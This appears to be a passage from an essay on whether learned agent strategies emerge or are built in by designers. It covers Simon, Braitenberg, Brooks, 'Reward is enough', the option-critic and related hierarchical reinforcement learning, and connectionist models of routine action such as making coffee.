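The objection is clearly right for simple learners. The number −0.98 already predicts everything the table entry for cell 2 will ever do, so calling the entry a little agent that dislikes cell 1 adds no predictive power. An option such as "run to the far end" is a better candidate for being called an agent, because it has its own policy and stopping rule. Even then, anyone who attributes goals to it should be able to show that doing so predicts more than reading its code does.

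### Which of these notions an experiment can settle

Experiments on learning programs cannot provide evidence for strong emergence, because rerunning a program recovers every strategy it learned. They cannot test Kim's exclusion argument either, since Kim and his critics would predict the same moves from the agent.

Finding a formula like the one for the corridor refutes a claim of weak emergence under Bedau's definition, whereas failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. It is easier to check whether a strategy is a real pattern and whether it is robust. An experimenter can write the strategy down as a short rule, test whether the rule predicts moves in new situations better than rival descriptions do, and then retrain the agent with different random numbers to see whether the strategy returns. In a small agent, the experimenter can check difference-making just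 as easily by changing the stored values and seeing which changes alter the behaviour.

None of those checks shows where the strategy came from. To find that out, someone has to read the design and see how much of the observer's language is already in it. The designer's aims, on which Chalmers's early definition depends, are harder to establish after the fact, because people easily convince themselves that they expected what they got. Ronald and colleagues mention in passing that one remedy is to write down one's expectations before running the system. Surprise can then be identified by a failed prediction instead of a feeling.

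## The view that strategies emerge, and the reply that the design has only moved

Researchers who think that strategies emerge usually look outside the agent for the source. They argue that a simple agent will learn to behave in complicated ways if it adapts to a complicated enough world. Their opponents reply that somebody chose that world, the reward and the agent's make-up, and may have built in the strategy by doing so.

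### The ant on the beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep little dune at an angle, detours around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon imagines that a friend shown an unlabelled sketch of the path might take it for the track of a skier, a boat beating upwind, or even a student's search for the proof of a theorem. The path is irregular and hard to describe, yet it seems to aim at something. The ant has only a rough sense of where home is, and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon concludes that the complexity lies in the surface of the beach. Another small creature with the same home might well take a very similar path.

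Simon meant this as an empirical hypothesis. He proposed testing it by giving an imaginary ant a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around whatever it can't climb, and seeing whether they account for the real ant's path. Although an ant is very complicated as a collection of cells, most of that detail may be irrelevant to where it walks.

Simon then makes the same claim about human beings, but he limits it to thinking and counts a person's memory as part of the environment. A learning agent's stored values are a kind of memory, so by that standard nearly everything the agent learns is outside it. All that remains is the claim that its learning rule is simple, which nobody in this dispute denies. The ant in the story also doesn't learn. It already has its rules for slopes and obstacles, presumably from evolution, so the story leaves open where such rules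 come from.

### Fear from two wires

Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) starts with even simpler creatures, including a small cart with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and more light makes the motor run faster. When a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left motor speeds up and the cart turns right, away from the lamp, then slows down in the dark. Braitenberg says an observer would call it a coward. If the wires cross, so that each sensor drives the opposite motor, the cart turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed, and the observer would call it aggressive.

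Two more carts have wires that slow the motors instead. With straight wires, the cart turns to face the lamp and stops in front of it. With crossed wires, the cart slows near the lamp but turns away and heads off, perhaps towards another lamp. Braitenberg calls this one an explorer.

Braitenberg points out that we put everything in the vehicles there ourselves, though readers often take them as a demonstration of emergence. He drew from them a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page about a simulator for the vehicles, explains that guessing a mechanism from behaviour is much harder than building one that produces the behaviour. Names such as "fear" also overstate what the vehicles can do, since they easily get stuck in corners, which we would not expect of a frightened animal.

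The vehicles do make it easier to believe that small updates could produce fear. Suppose each sensor had a wire to both motors, and learning could strengthen or weaken each wire a little at a time. A penalty for bright light could then turn an aggressor into a coward through changes that each affected only the strength of a wire. But the designer would still have supplied the two sensors, the two motors and the possibility of connecting them either way.

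### Designed layers on a real robot

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Rodney Brooks, 1986) describes a robot that falls between Braitenberg's carts and a learning agent. Most roboticists at the time split a robot's control system into stages that sensed, modelled the world, planned and then acted. Brooks split it into layers by behaviour. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it explore by heading for distant places that look reachable. Five more layers, for tasks such as making maps and reasoning about objects, were planned but not yet built.

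Each layer consists of small modules that send each other messages, with no central controller. In the bottom layer, one module treats every object the robot's twelve sonars detect as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls off with the square of the distance. Another module drives the robot in the direction of the total push when it is large, and a third stops the robot if something is dead ahead. The wandering layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds. A higher layer takes over by replacing the messages of a lower one, which otherwise keeps running.

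With only the bottom layer switched on, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. Nobody had written a module for being herded. With all three layers running, a sonar error sometimes gave the robot a goal on the far side of a wall. It drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall. After a few seconds, a module that checks whether the robot is idle started a new search for open space, and the robot went off in another direction. An observer would say that it had given up on a hopeless goal, although no module represented a goal as hopeless.

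So the herding and the giving up are emergent in the sense that nobody put them in, while avoiding, wandering and exploring are not. Brooks says openly that he divided the problem according to the behaviour he wanted to see from the outside. The observer's vocabulary was in the design from the start, and the robot did no learning that could have produced it. (He also cites Simon for the idea that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment, and adds that the complexity may be something an observer ascribes.)

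How far this approach can go is a separate dispute. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, grants that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but holds that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much easier with them. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, thinks that Brooks's robots contain about as much representation as traditional AI systems do, and that the real difference is their lack of central control. If Müller is right, the robots show that coherent conduct is possible without a central controller, but not that it is possible without designed parts.

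### One reward in a rich world

The most ambitious statement of the emergence view comes from four reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Reward can express a very wide range of goals. A squirrel's goal might be to stay fed, and a kitchen robot's to keep the kitchen clean.
2. In a rich environment, collecting a lot of reward takes many abilities. The squirrel has to recognise nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels about them.
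3. Any behaviour that maximises the reward must therefore include those abilities, even if nobody set a separate objective for each of them.
4. Many different rewards would call for much the same abilities, so the reward doesn't need careful crafting.
5. The most general way to maximise reward is to learn by trial and error. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment should therefore acquire the abilities in practice.

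The fourth step makes the thesis interesting, because it is easy to produce a behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Silver and colleagues claim that even a reward of 1 for every round pebble collected would be enough to produce a wide range of abilities. To collect as many pebbles as possible, an agent might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation.

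Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. No one had to reward caution separately, because a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty. However, AlphaZero started with the rules and a procedure for searching through possible future moves, so at least one general strategy, looking ahead, was designed in.

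One of the four, Richard Sutton, had made the historical case two years earlier in a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first and then held the programs back. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he says, those programs were eventually overtaken by search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power. He concludes that builders should supply ways of discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered. His argument is about which programs perform best in the long run. It gives designers a reason to stop writing strategies by hand, but even on Sutton's account the successful programs keep some designed structure, such as the built-in assumption in vision networks that an object looks the same wherever it appears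 in a picture.

*Reward is enough* is mostly about where strategies come from and has little to do with deriving them from updates. Silver and colleagues explicitly set aside the nature of the agent and reason from the task. If they are right, we could often use the fact that enemies reduce an agent's reward to predict that it will learn to avoid them, without knowing how any update works.

### How much the designer has already supplied

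A sceptic can first question how broadly this argument defines "the environment". Silver and colleagues define the agent as only the part that makes decisions, so the environment includes its body, its sensors, the actions open to it and the source of the reward. Reward, inputs, actions and environment are four of the eight places where a designer can influence a strategy without writing it, and anyone who starts from "one reward in a rich environment" takes all four for granted.

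The reward can also contain much of the intelligence. The kitchen robot's reward measures cleanliness, and a footnote suggests that a person might inspect the kitchen from time to time. In that case the inspector can already tell clean from dirty, and the robot learns to do so from the inspector's verdicts. The pebble collector likewise needs something that recognises round pebbles before it can receive its first reward. The article also lists teachers, tools and libraries among the things that might shape an agent's abilities, but an agent that picks up a strategy from a library hasn't invented it.

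Silver and colleagues answer that some form of intelligence will appear whatever the details of the environment, just as children in very different cultures all develop sophisticated abilities. This reply is fair for intelligence in general but weaker for a particular strategy. Whether an agent learns to keep its distance from an enemy depends on details such as how often the agent slips and how far the enemy can lunge.

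In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He complains that its defenders offer no specific evidence and keep pointing out that known solutions are consistent with it. He is right about the squirrel, which the article says "must presumably" have the abilities listed. The first three steps also seem hard to refute, because if a successful agent lacked an ability, a defender could always say that its environment hadn't demanded it. The fifth step is much less vague, because anyone can test it by building a learner and putting it in a rich environment. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue instead that a single number can't properly represent several competing objectives. They think reward should have several components, which would give the designer more to specify.

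The sceptic finally argues that to call a strategy "emergent" is only to express surprise at it, so someone who understood the design better would have no use for the word. Ronald and colleagues made surprise only one of their three conditions for emergence.

### The same quarrel in psychology

Psychologists had a version of this argument in a pair of 2010 articles about how to model the human mind. *Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) argued for emergence with another example about ants. Some anthills rise 7.5 metres and contain an elaborate network of passages, but the ants have no blueprint. They carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and the passages are a by-product.

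Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, take a top-down approach. They first work out the ideal solution to a problem the mind faces, such as how to generalise from a few examples, and then look for algorithms that approximate it and neurons that could run them. In this tradition, the modeller usually supplies a set of possible structures, such as a family tree of animal kinds, and the model uses data to select among them.

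McClelland and colleagues reply with a network that learns facts about plants and animals. Its input is an item and a context, such as "canary" and "can", and its target is the list of correct completions, in this case "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". After each attempt, learning adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. The network first learns to separate plants from animals, and only later to separate kinds of animal. In one run where dogs were especially common in the training data, it went through a phase of calling a goat a dog. Nobody gave the network a tree of categories, and a strict tree would leave out the features that predators share across birds, fish and mammals.

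A sceptic will say that the tree was already in the data, because the modellers supplied correct lists of properties, and an animal's list resembles another animal's more than it resembles a plant's. That is true, but the rival models need the same data, and they need the candidate structures as well. The models differ mainly in what the learner starts with. McClelland and colleagues allow general biases from the learning procedure and the shape of the network, but try to do without biases about particular subjects. They list how far such general biases can go as an open question.

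The two camps also disagree about the value of higher-level descriptions. Griffiths and colleagues say emergentists see such descriptions as, at best, approximations to the mechanistic truth. McClelland and colleagues object that they give equal weight to function, algorithm and mechanism. But they also say that their rivals' structures have "no real basis" in the processes that produce thought, so Griffiths and colleagues seem roughly right about them.

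The best evidence for the view that strategies emerge is an experiment with babies. An adult hides a toy several times in place A, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the baby watches. Babies of eight to ten months tend to reach for A again. The traditional explanation is that they don't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. In the rival model, past reaches leave a trace in the system that plans the direction of the next reach, and after a short delay this trace has more influence than seeing the toy hidden at B. The model predicted that babies would sometimes reach back to A even when there was no toy, and that the error would disappear if somebody changed the baby's posture before the last trial. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

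Neither result makes much sense if the error comes from a belief about objects. Here a lower-level model explains the error better than a plausible higher-level description does. This supports the claim about modelling but gives little evidence about where strategies come from, since the researchers gave the model a ready-made system for planning reaches.

### What a claim of emergence has to show

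Language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, have made the sceptic's point about data more pressing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews what people have called emergent in these systems. People often used the word for a sudden jump in a test score. For example, on sums with three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion adjustable weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Others used it for any ability that nobody had explicitly trained, or for an internal model of the world.

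Krakauer and colleagues don't think that surprise or a sudden jump in performance is enough to show emergence. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the final loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that improvement emergent. In what they call "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, complex properties come from many simple parts that follow simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the complexity comes largely from a complex environment or complex inputs. They argue that the more knowledge about the world language already contains, the weaker the case for emergence in a model that learned from it.

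They say that the word typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation, which allows a simpler description.
- **Criticality.** The system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation needs a new description.
- **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
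- **Novel bases.** It discovers a small internal "alphabet" in which it can encode regularities.
- **Generalisation.** What it learned on one task helps it with different ones.

For language models, they demand at minimum that researchers identify a small number of internal variables that explain and predict the behaviour without reference to the individual weights.

The corridor agent fails this test. In a corridor of forty cells, its table holds eighty separate numbers, two for each cell. An observer can write a short formula for how the danger shrinks with distance, but the formula is not in the table, so the agent would have to learn a forty-first cell from scratch. A network that learned something like "distance to the enemy" and used it to choose moves would come much closer to passing. The test is therefore stricter than Dennett's, which the agent passes because an observer can summarise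 its moves in one short rule.

The account is weakest where it says that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Whether training programs a strategy is the question in dispute, and Krakauer and colleagues also count flocking as emergent, although evolution shaped the birds' steering rules. Their contrast between emergent properties and the behaviour that a designer was aiming at is more useful, but it still leaves hard cases, such as arithmetic in language models. These models are trained to predict the next word, with no explicit goal of doing arithmetic, but in a text that reads "212 + 365 =", the next word is 577.

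### Twenty rooms with two levers

Each side's argument contains a step that doesn't follow, and a small example shows both. An agent has to pass through twenty rooms, each with two levers. One lever opens the door to the next room, and the other ends the attempt with no reward. Opening the last door gives a reward of 1. A random number generator chose which lever opens each door, and nobody has looked at the settings. The agent is a greedy Q-learner with a step size of 1. All its values start at 0, and it breaks ties at random.

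There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty levers, and only one earns the reward. An agent that maximises reward must therefore pull those twenty levers, just as the squirrel must find its nuts. But until the agent first reaches the reward, every update replaces a 0 with a 0. It is only guessing, and will need about a million attempts on average to succeed. So the fact that a strategy would be rewarded doesn't entail that learning will find it.

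A designer can help in several ways:

| What the designer adds | Average attempts until the agent gets through all twenty rooms | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 million | Nothing about the levers |
| Starts the agent in the last room, and moves the start back one room after each success | 40 | The order of the rooms |
| A small reward for every door that opens | 21 | That opening doors leads to the final reward |
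| A starting value of 1 for every correct lever | 1 | All twenty levers |

All four agents can end up pulling the same levers. In the last row, the designer wrote the strategy down. In the second and third rows, the designer chose the environment or the reward with some care, which made learning tens of thousands of times faster, but couldn't have named a single correct lever. So choosing the environment doesn't entail specifying the strategy either.

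The sceptic can still say that the environment contained the strategy, since anyone who took the doors apart could read off the right levers. But the same is true of environments that nobody designed, so this doesn't show that a designer put the strategy in. The objection is more serious when a designer keeps changing the set-up until the desired behaviour appears, as the team with the simulated glider did with its reward. Even then, the designer's help is limited. Trying eight set-ups without knowing the levers and keeping the best one adds about as much information as setting three of the twenty levers correctly, because three levers can be set in eight ways.

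Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee efficient learning and that one can construct environments in which it fails. They need a reason to think that rich environments resemble the middle rows of the table more than the first. Self-play provides one for board games. AlphaZero always faced an opponent about as strong as itself, so even as a beginner it won about half of its decisive games and had something to learn from. Natural environments don't always give a beginner such frequent success.

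The agent in the twenty rooms also gets another attempt after every mistake, as does the agent in the corridor, which can meet the enemy as often as it needs to. But a newborn gazelle that had to learn about lions by trial and error would probably not survive its first mistake. Silver and colleagues use this example and concede that such an animal may need to understand how to evade predators before it has had any chance to learn. They say this knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from design in artificial agents.

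## The view that hierarchy must be built in or searched for

Many tasks people want agents to do are longer than the twenty rooms, where unaided guessing already took about a million attempts. Hierarchical reinforcement learning in effect shortens such tasks by having a higher level of the agent choose among multi-step skills, which a lower level carries out. Researchers who work this way doubt that a flat agent, which has a single policy and chooses one action at a time, can find long strategies in a reasonable time. Some write the skills by hand, and others write a procedure that searches for them.

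### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a warehouse robot can move one square north, south, east or west, and earns a reward only if its thirtieth move brings it to a parcel. There are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of thirty moves. If exactly one of them works, a simulator that tries a million random sequences per second will take more than 36,000 years on average to find it. If the robot instead has six skills, such as "go through the nearest door", and three of them in the right order lead to the parcel, there are only 6³ = 216 sequences of three skills, so random guessing takes 216 attempts on average.

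But somebody has to make sure that at least one of the 216 sequences succeeds. Telling the robot 26 of its thirty moves would have narrowed the search about as much, since four unknown moves leave 4⁴ = 256 possibilities. By this count, most of the strategy was already in the skills before the robot began to learn. Unlike a list of 26 moves, though, the skills are something the robot can reuse to fetch a different parcel.

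The figure of 10¹⁸ also makes flat agents look worse than they usually are, because most tasks have more than one solution. If the floor is open and the parcel lies fifteen squares north and fifteen squares east, the robot can make those moves in any order, so about 155 million sequences succeed. Guessing then takes about 7 billion attempts, which is still far too many for a real robot, though a simulator could run that many in a couple of hours.

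Skills also help an agent that doesn't know where to go. If an agent in a corridor flips a coin at every step to choose between moving left and right, it ends up a little over four cells from its starting point, on average, after thirty steps. If it flips the coin only once every ten steps and keeps moving in the same direction in between, it averages fifteen cells.

Even after the robot finds the parcel, it is hard to tell which of its thirty moves contributed to the reward. REINFORCE makes all thirty more likely, including any that were wasted. One-step Q-learning is more selective but slow because, as in the corridor, value moves back only one step on each pass. The first move gets no credit until the thirtieth pass.

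### Options

The usual formal definition of such a skill, or option, comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts:

- a starting set, which contains the states in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy π, which chooses the actions while the option is running
- a stopping rule β, which gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in a given state.

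The option "run to the far end" can start in any cell of the corridor except the last. Its policy always steps away from the enemy, and its termination probability β is 1 in the last cell and 0 everywhere else. A single action also counts as an option that ends after one step, so an agent can mix skills with ordinary moves. The definition doesn't specify where options come from. An earlier version of the work, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, allows for options supplied in advance, options the agent learns, and combinations of the two.

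An agent can learn the value of an option in much the same way as the value of an action. Suppose it starts option O in state S, runs it for k steps, collects rewards R₁ to R_k on the way and stops in state S′. The Q-learning update becomes:

Q(S, O) ← Q(S, O) + α [R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹R_k + γᵏ maxₒ Q(S′, o) − Q(S, O)]

This is the ordinary update with one long step instead of a short one. Suppose the robot's thirty moves consist of three skills of ten moves each. The last move earns a reward of 10, the discount rate is 0.9 and the step size is 1. All values start at 0, and the robot takes the same successful route every time.

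- On the first pass, the third skill gets the value 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 3.87.
- On the second pass, the second skill gets 0.9¹⁰ × 3.87, or about 1.35.
- On the third pass, the first skill gets 0.9¹⁰ × 1.35, or about 0.47.

After three passes over the same route, a flat Q-learner has learned values for only its last three moves (10, 9 and 8.1). Its opening move reaches the same value of 0.47 on the thirtieth pass. Flat agents can avoid much of this delay by using updates that carry an error back over many steps at once, so slow credit assignment is a weaker argument for hierarchy than the size of the search.

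### Managers and workers

In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a different arrangement called feudal reinforcement learning. A manager sets a subgoal and a worker tries to reach it. The worker's reward depends only on whether it reaches the subgoal, even if doing so doesn't help with the task. The manager doesn't need information about how the worker gets there.

Suppose the manager sends the worker to the north door when the parcel is behind the south door. The worker gets a reward for arriving and becomes better at reaching doors, while the manager gets nothing and learns to pick a different door next time. The worker only has to plan ten moves and the manager three choices, so neither has to plan all thirty moves. But both learn at once. If the worker can't yet reach the south door, the manager may learn that the south door is worthless, which will no longer be true once the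 worker improves.

In Dayan and Hinton's scheme, the designer divided up the space in which managers could set goals. In 2017, Vezhnevets and colleagues removed some of that work with two neural networks, a manager and a worker. The manager's goals are directions in an internal space that the system learns. The researchers didn't have to list subgoals such as doors, but they still chose the two levels, the worker's reward for following the manager's directions, and how many steps ahead the manager plans.

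### Why learned options tend to disappear

The option-critic leaves still more to learning. Bacon, Harb and Precup, in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), extended policy-gradient learning so that an agent could learn its options from the ordinary reward for the task, without any subgoals. The designer decides how many options there are, and usually lets every option start anywhere. Their policies and stopping rules start out more or less random, and two updates shape them:

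θ ← θ + α Q(S, O, A) ∇ ln π(A|S, O, θ)

ν ← ν − α [Q(S′, O) − V(S′)] ∇ β(S′, O, ν)

The weights θ belong to the options' policies and the weights ν to their stopping rules. Q(S, O, A) is the value of taking action A in state S while option O is running, so the first update makes high-value actions more likely within that option. In the second update, Q(S′, O) is the value of carrying on with the current option, and V(S′) is the expected value of choosing afresh. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, the update lowers the probability of stopping when carrying on is worth more, so the option lasts longer. It raises that probability when choosing afresh is worth more.

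In practice, the levels tend to vanish, even though this seems to be a way to get them from low-level updates alone. Suppose that two options are worth 5 and 4 in some state, and the higher level always picks the better one. V is then 5. The difference Q − V is 0 for the better option and −1 for the worse one, and it can never be positive, because no option is worth more than the best. So the second update can shorten options but never lengthen them. Whenever errors in the estimates make the running option look slightly worse than another, it becomes a little more likely to stop, and nothing reverses this, so options may eventually last only a single step.

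Now suppose the higher level picks an option at random a tenth of the time. It chooses the better option with probability 0.95, so V is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 4 = 4.95. The better option has an advantage of 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, so that option becomes less likely to stop. If the same option is better nearly everywhere, it will eventually hardly ever stop. This is quite likely, since the option the agent uses most also gets the most practice. That option then becomes the whole policy, and the agent is flat again.

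Neither outcome loses any reward. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains why options that agents learn purely to increase the return tend to disappear in the long run: single actions are enough to solve any such task optimally. This counts against the view that reward alone will produce a hierarchy, since the updates do nothing to preserve the levels once they stop helping.

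Designers have several ways to make options last longer. In *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), Harb and colleagues penalize the agent for switching with a "deliberation cost", which changes the bracket in the second update to Q − V + η. If the current option is worth 4.9 and a fresh choice is worth 5, the bracket is −0.1 without the cost, and the option becomes more likely to stop. With η = 0.2, the bracket is +0.1 and the option becomes less likely to stop, though an option worth only 4 would still become more likely to stop. If η is too large, no option ever stops.

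Other designers fix the length of options directly, for example by making every option stop with probability 0.1 at each step, so that it lasts ten steps on average. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) keeps the update for the options' policies but replaces the objective for stopping with one that favours options whose effects are easy to tell apart. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) lets each option attend to different parts of the input, so that the agent is less likely to rely on a single option.

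The deliberation cost is the least arbitrary of these. If choosing takes time or energy, then the cost is part of the task, and an agent that sticks with a skill is making good use of limited resources. Harb and colleagues defend it on those grounds, drawing on Simon's work on how agents with limited computing power should decide. But in most simulations the environment pauses while the agent thinks, so η is just a number the researcher picked to get longer options.

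### What the levels are for

If levels can't raise the best possible reward, they need to be useful in some other way. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) say that hierarchy can help an agent explore, assign credit and transfer what it has learned to new tasks. They add that it can reduce the computation needed for planning, because a model of a whole skill covers many steps at once, which also gives errors fewer chances to accumulate. Hierarchy can also make an agent easier to follow, since "reach the stairs" means more to an observer than a list of forces at a robot's joints.

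They compare an agent with skills to a programmer who uses a high-level language. Somebody with unlimited time and only one program to write might get the fastest code by using assembly language, which controls the hardware directly. Most programmers accept slower code because they can write it sooner and reuse the parts. Similarly, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the motor control, but it may fail at a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

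A badly chosen skill can do more harm than that. Suppose an agent in a long corridor chooses at random among "step left", "step right" and "run to the far end". To get ten cells away from the far end, it must make at least ten choices in a row without choosing to run. The chance of ten such choices in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, even before counting steps in the wrong direction. A flat agent would see much more of the corridor. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poor match between the hierarchy and the task can slow learning or rule out the best policy.

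Searching for skills has a price of its own. Klissarov and colleagues call it a common pitfall that finding the structure of a problem can take more experience and computation than solving the problem with a flat agent. The cost makes more sense if the agent will face many related tasks. Suppose a flat agent needs a million steps for each task. A hierarchical agent spends 5 million steps finding its skills and then needs only 200,000 steps per task. It will have used fewer steps in total from the seventh task onward. (These are made-up numbers, and experimenters disagree about how large the savings are in practice.)

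The search also needs a criterion, because the number of possible sets of options is enormous. Klissarov and colleagues group the methods by where the skills come from, which can be the agent's own experience, recorded data or a large pretrained model. The methods differ even more in their idea of a good skill:

| Method | What makes a good skill |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck discovery | It reaches a place that many routes pass through, such as a doorway |
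| Spectral methods | It takes the agent to parts of the environment that random movement is slow to reach |
| Sequentially composable options | It ends where another skill can begin |
| Empowerment maximization | It leads to outcomes that differ recognisably from those of other skills |
| Hindsight learning | It reaches a state that the agent once reached by accident, as if that had been the goal |
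| Learning from recorded behaviour | It reproduces a stretch of behaviour that recurs in the recordings |
| Language-model guidance | It fits a goal or a reward function that the language model supplies |
| Environment reward | It earns more reward on the task, as in the option-critic |

The designer of a bottleneck method knows that doorways tend to matter but doesn't have to know where they are, just as a designer could reward every open door in the twenty rooms without knowing the levers. The agent discovers the particular skill itself, guided by the designer's idea of what a skill is for. The method in the last row adds the least to the task itself, and its options tend to collapse unless somebody adds a penalty or a clock. This favours those who build levels in, at least for an agent with a single task.

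### Making coffee with and without schemas

Psychologists have argued over the same question about everyday routines, most of which seem to have levels. Making coffee includes adding sugar, which includes picking up a spoon. In 1951 Karl Lashley pointed out that a simple chain, in which each action triggers the next, can't explain such routines. People pick up a spoon in many situations and do different things with it afterwards, so they must also keep track of what they are in the middle of doing.

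Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice modelled routine action in 2000 with a hierarchy of units that they built by hand. Their program for making coffee has a unit, or schema, for each routine and subroutine. Goals link the levels, and the lowest level consists of simple actions. An active schema excites the schemas below it, and rival schemas inhibit each other.

Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), object that models of this kind rarely explain how people acquire the hierarchy. The few models that do learn must be given the start and end of each subroutine in advance, but there is evidence that people work out those boundaries from their knowledge of the sequences. Botvinick and Plaut also describe a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single schema for adding sugar can't vary the amount to suit the customer,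 and three separate schemas wouldn't capture that the routines are nearly the same.

Their alternative is a flat recurrent network, meaning one whose internal units also receive their own previous activity as input. It works as follows:

- The input describes the object that the model is looking at and the object in its hand, using features such as "cup", "torn" and "brown liquid".
- Fifty internal units combine this input with their own activity from the previous step.
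- The output is one of nineteen actions, such as "pour", "stir" or "look at the spoon".
- A small simulation of the table top works out the effect of each action and supplies the next input.

Botvinick and Plaut's network has no unit that stands for making coffee or adding sugar. They trained it on four versions of a coffee routine, one of them 37 steps long, two versions of a tea routine, and 267 single-step examples of what a person might reasonably do with each arrangement of objects. Training corrected the network's choice of action at every step. After 20,000 passes, they let it act by itself 300 times, and it completed a correct routine every time. A retrained version also served the waiter's three customers without a mistake.

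The network keeps track of where it is in a task through small differences in its internal activity. When it adds sugar, its fifty units go through almost the same series of states whether it is making coffee or tea, but the slight difference is enough for it to move on to the cream only when making coffee.

Botvinick and Plaut's result shows that a flat network can carry out a task that has levels, which undermines the assumption that such behaviour needs a mechanism with matching levels. It doesn't show that a flat agent could have found the routine by trial and error. With nineteen actions, there are about 2 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of 37 steps, though many are physically impossible, such as those that involve pouring from an empty hand. The network never had to search through them, because a teacher supplied the right action at every step of training. The teacher's sequences also contained the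 subroutines, since the same series of sugar-adding steps appeared in several places. The result therefore doesn't weaken the argument for levels based on the size of the search.

### What happens when the network is damaged

Botvinick and Plaut's best evidence comes from their network's errors. They added random noise to its internal units after each step, to simulate distraction or brain damage, and compared the resulting errors with those that people make.

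With a little noise added, the network made most of its errors at the transitions between subroutines, as absent-minded people do. It would add sugar twice, leave it out, or put cream in the tea, but it usually performed even a misplaced subroutine correctly from start to finish. The rarer tea-making had been in training, the more often the network lapsed into the coffee routine while making tea. The odds of putting cream in the tea were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee, 0.07 when they were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. When people make such slips, they also tend to lapse from a rarer task into a more common one.

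The model also predicted that distracting people midway through a subroutine should cause more errors at the transition to the next one than distracting them just before that transition. While the network adds cream, it has to keep track of whether it has already added sugar. Its internal states for "sugar added" and "no sugar yet" are most alike in the middle of the cream routine, so noise can most easily turn one into the other there. The mistake appears only later, when the network selects what to do next. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed the prediction by repeatedly interrupting people who were making coffee. The result is impressive for a flat model because most people would naturally expect an interruption right at the decision to do the most harm.

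As Botvinick and Plaut increased the noise, the network's routines broke down, and the proportion of actions that belonged to no completed subroutine rose smoothly from zero without noise to 58% at the highest level. One month after a brain-damaged patient began having trouble with everyday tasks, the proportion was about half, and it then gradually fell. Omissions also made up a growing share of the network's errors as noise increased, as they do in more severely affected patients. Cooper and Shallice's model hadn't reproduced that pattern. The exact figures matched less well. At one moderate noise level, 77% of the network's errors were omissions, compared with the usual 30–40% in studies of patients.

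### The dispute over goals

Cooper and Shallice replied to Botvinick and Plaut with arguments and further simulations in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006). They read Botvinick and Plaut as claiming that schemas and goals are by-products with no causal role, at least in routine behaviour, and concluded that a model needs explicit schemas and goals that cause behaviour. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* calls the training of Botvinick and Plaut's network implausible and says the network can't account for how people direct their actions towards goals. It proposes learning from reward as a remedy for both problems.

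Someone who wants sugar in their tea and finds the packet already open will just pour it, even if they have never practised that case. A network that has only learned which action usually comes next may lack this flexibility, because it doesn't represent sweet tea as the goal. Two experiments in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* support the critics' objection about goals. People adapted their routines to changed circumstances quite readily, and their choices depended on more than how often steps had followed each other.

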